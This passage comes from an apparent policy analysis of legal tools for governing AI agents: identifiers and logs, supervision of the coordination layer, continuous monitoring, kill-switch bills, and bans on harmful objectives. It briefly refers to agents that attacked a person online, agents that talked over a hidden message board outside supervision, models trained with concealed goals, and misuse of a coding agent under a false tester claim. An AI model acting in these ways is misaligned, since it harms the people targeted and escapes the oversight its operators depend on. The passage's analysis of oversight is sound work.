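Alan Chan and colleagues examine a less drastic approach in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An agent would carry an identifier that shows it is an AI and can link it to a responsible person. Logs would record what the agent did, and real-time monitoring could flag problems. When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer online, the volunteer could have used an identifier to find its operator, and logs could have shown whether the operator had ordered the attack.

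A draft bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) contains some of the same ideas. It would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and have a federal standards body identify ways for agents to prove they are authorised.

The people the police most want to trace have the most reason to leave the identifier out. The fraudsters in case 2 control their own software, and their agent works because its victims think it is human. Websites and banks could refuse unidentified agents, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. Identifiers are therefore more useful for finding out who is responsible for an accident than for catching criminals. Because they would also leave a detailed record of what honest users asked their agents to do, the link to a person's name should probably stay sealed until an authority has a good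 reason to open it.

#### The layer that coordinates agents

Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg (2026) propose oversight of the software that coordinates agents, which divides a job between them, passes messages and decides which tools each may use. This software can be the only place where the whole plan is visible, for instance when an operator splits a job between several companies' models. A rule could require its provider to keep a common log, limit the agents' permissions and be able to stop them all at once.

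Such a rule would suit businesses that buy a ready-made platform for running many agents. It would do less in case 2, because the group can write its own coordinating program or download a free one. Supervising only the official layer would also have missed the agents' message board in case 4, so the duty would have to cover any channel the agents could use.

#### Continuous monitoring

Gardhouse and colleagues consider occasional checks of agents inadequate, which suggests that public bodies should monitor agents continuously. For instance, an authority might receive automatic alerts when a company's agents contact systems outside a test. In case 4, unexpected traffic between supposedly isolated agents could have triggered an alert before the attack.

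The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from two House members, would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Representative Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

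Continuous monitoring would let the state see a great deal of private activity, since people use agents to read their email and manage their money. It would also need far more staff than the AI Office has. Both problems would be smaller if monitoring covered only companies' internal tests, which contain little customer data and are where the worst known break-ins began. The monitoring would still miss an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer.

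### Should the law ban harmful objectives?

The most direct rule would make it illegal to build or run an agent with a harmful objective, even if the agent has not yet done anything. Texas already bans AI systems with a few harmful purposes, but a general ban would need a much broader definition of harm. That definition would have to exclude lawful goals that hurt someone, such as taking customers from a competitor. The most workable definition would cover goals that would be serious crimes if achieved.

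English law already comes close to this for fraud. The Fraud Act 2006 criminalises making or possessing an article for use in fraud, and an "article" includes electronic data. The instruction file in case 2 could therefore count as an article, even though it is only text.

#### Proving the goal

An agent's goal is easy to prove if investigators find it written down, but it may not be stated openly. A builder can train a goal into a model without writing it in the instructions, or disguise it in neutral wording. An agent that edits its own instructions may also have a goal that no person wrote.

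Prosecutors could infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, but that would be risky. The agents in case 4 behaved much like a gang of hackers, and an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions can make it look as if its owner wanted the harm. To avoid punishing the wrong person, a ban would have to require proof that the defendant chose the objective, which raises the same problem of intent as existing criminal law.

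#### Exempting tests and research

Security testers routinely tell agents to break into computers, and some safety researchers train models with hidden harmful goals to practise detecting such goals. A ban on harmful objectives without exemptions would stop this work, which makes agents safer. The EU's hacking directive is a good template because it punishes only conduct "without right", requires direct intent that someone use a tool to commit a crime, and mentions people whom a company assigns to test its security.

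For agents, the exemption could require permission from the target's owner, isolation from other systems and a record of the test. Permission matters most, because anyone can claim to be a tester, as the spies who misused Claude Code did. The conditions should also be cheap to meet, or only large companies will be able to do this research.

#### Would it deter anyone?

A ban would add little in case 2, where the group already risks prison for fraud, or in case 3, where discrimination is already illegal. It would not apply in case 4, because nobody chose a harmful goal. It might deter the person in case 1, but spending police time on someone whose agent writes alarming tweets is hard to justify.

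The better argument for a ban is that it would let the authorities act earlier. Police could arrest someone who had equipped an agent to sabotage a water supply before any attempt was made, and a hosting company would have a clear reason to close the account. Legislators could get most of this benefit by extending Article 7 of the hacking directive to cover an agent's instructions and a short list of other serious crimes, while keeping its requirement of direct intent. That seems better than a general ban, which would add little protection and raise harder questions about jokes, fiction and research.

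### The case for using existing powers

Some lawyers and officials think authorities should use their existing powers before legislators create new ones. Ohm told the Senate that state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices could be used to hold AI companies accountable, since common law has long adapted to new situations. Bailey doubts that rewriting the CFAA for agents would help, because such laws are meant to apply whatever the technology. The EU can already fine negligent model providers without proving criminal intent.

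This view is persuasive for large companies with a known address. Authorities have barely used these powers on agents, so it is too early to say the powers have failed, and a new statute would take years to pass and interpret. The view is weaker for harm that existing law covers poorly, such as an unreported near miss or a lawful agent that is dangerously good at hacking. Ohm does not treat the choice as exclusive, since he also encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Victims would then not have to prove that a company was careless, which is often the hardest part of a claim when the company holds all the logs.
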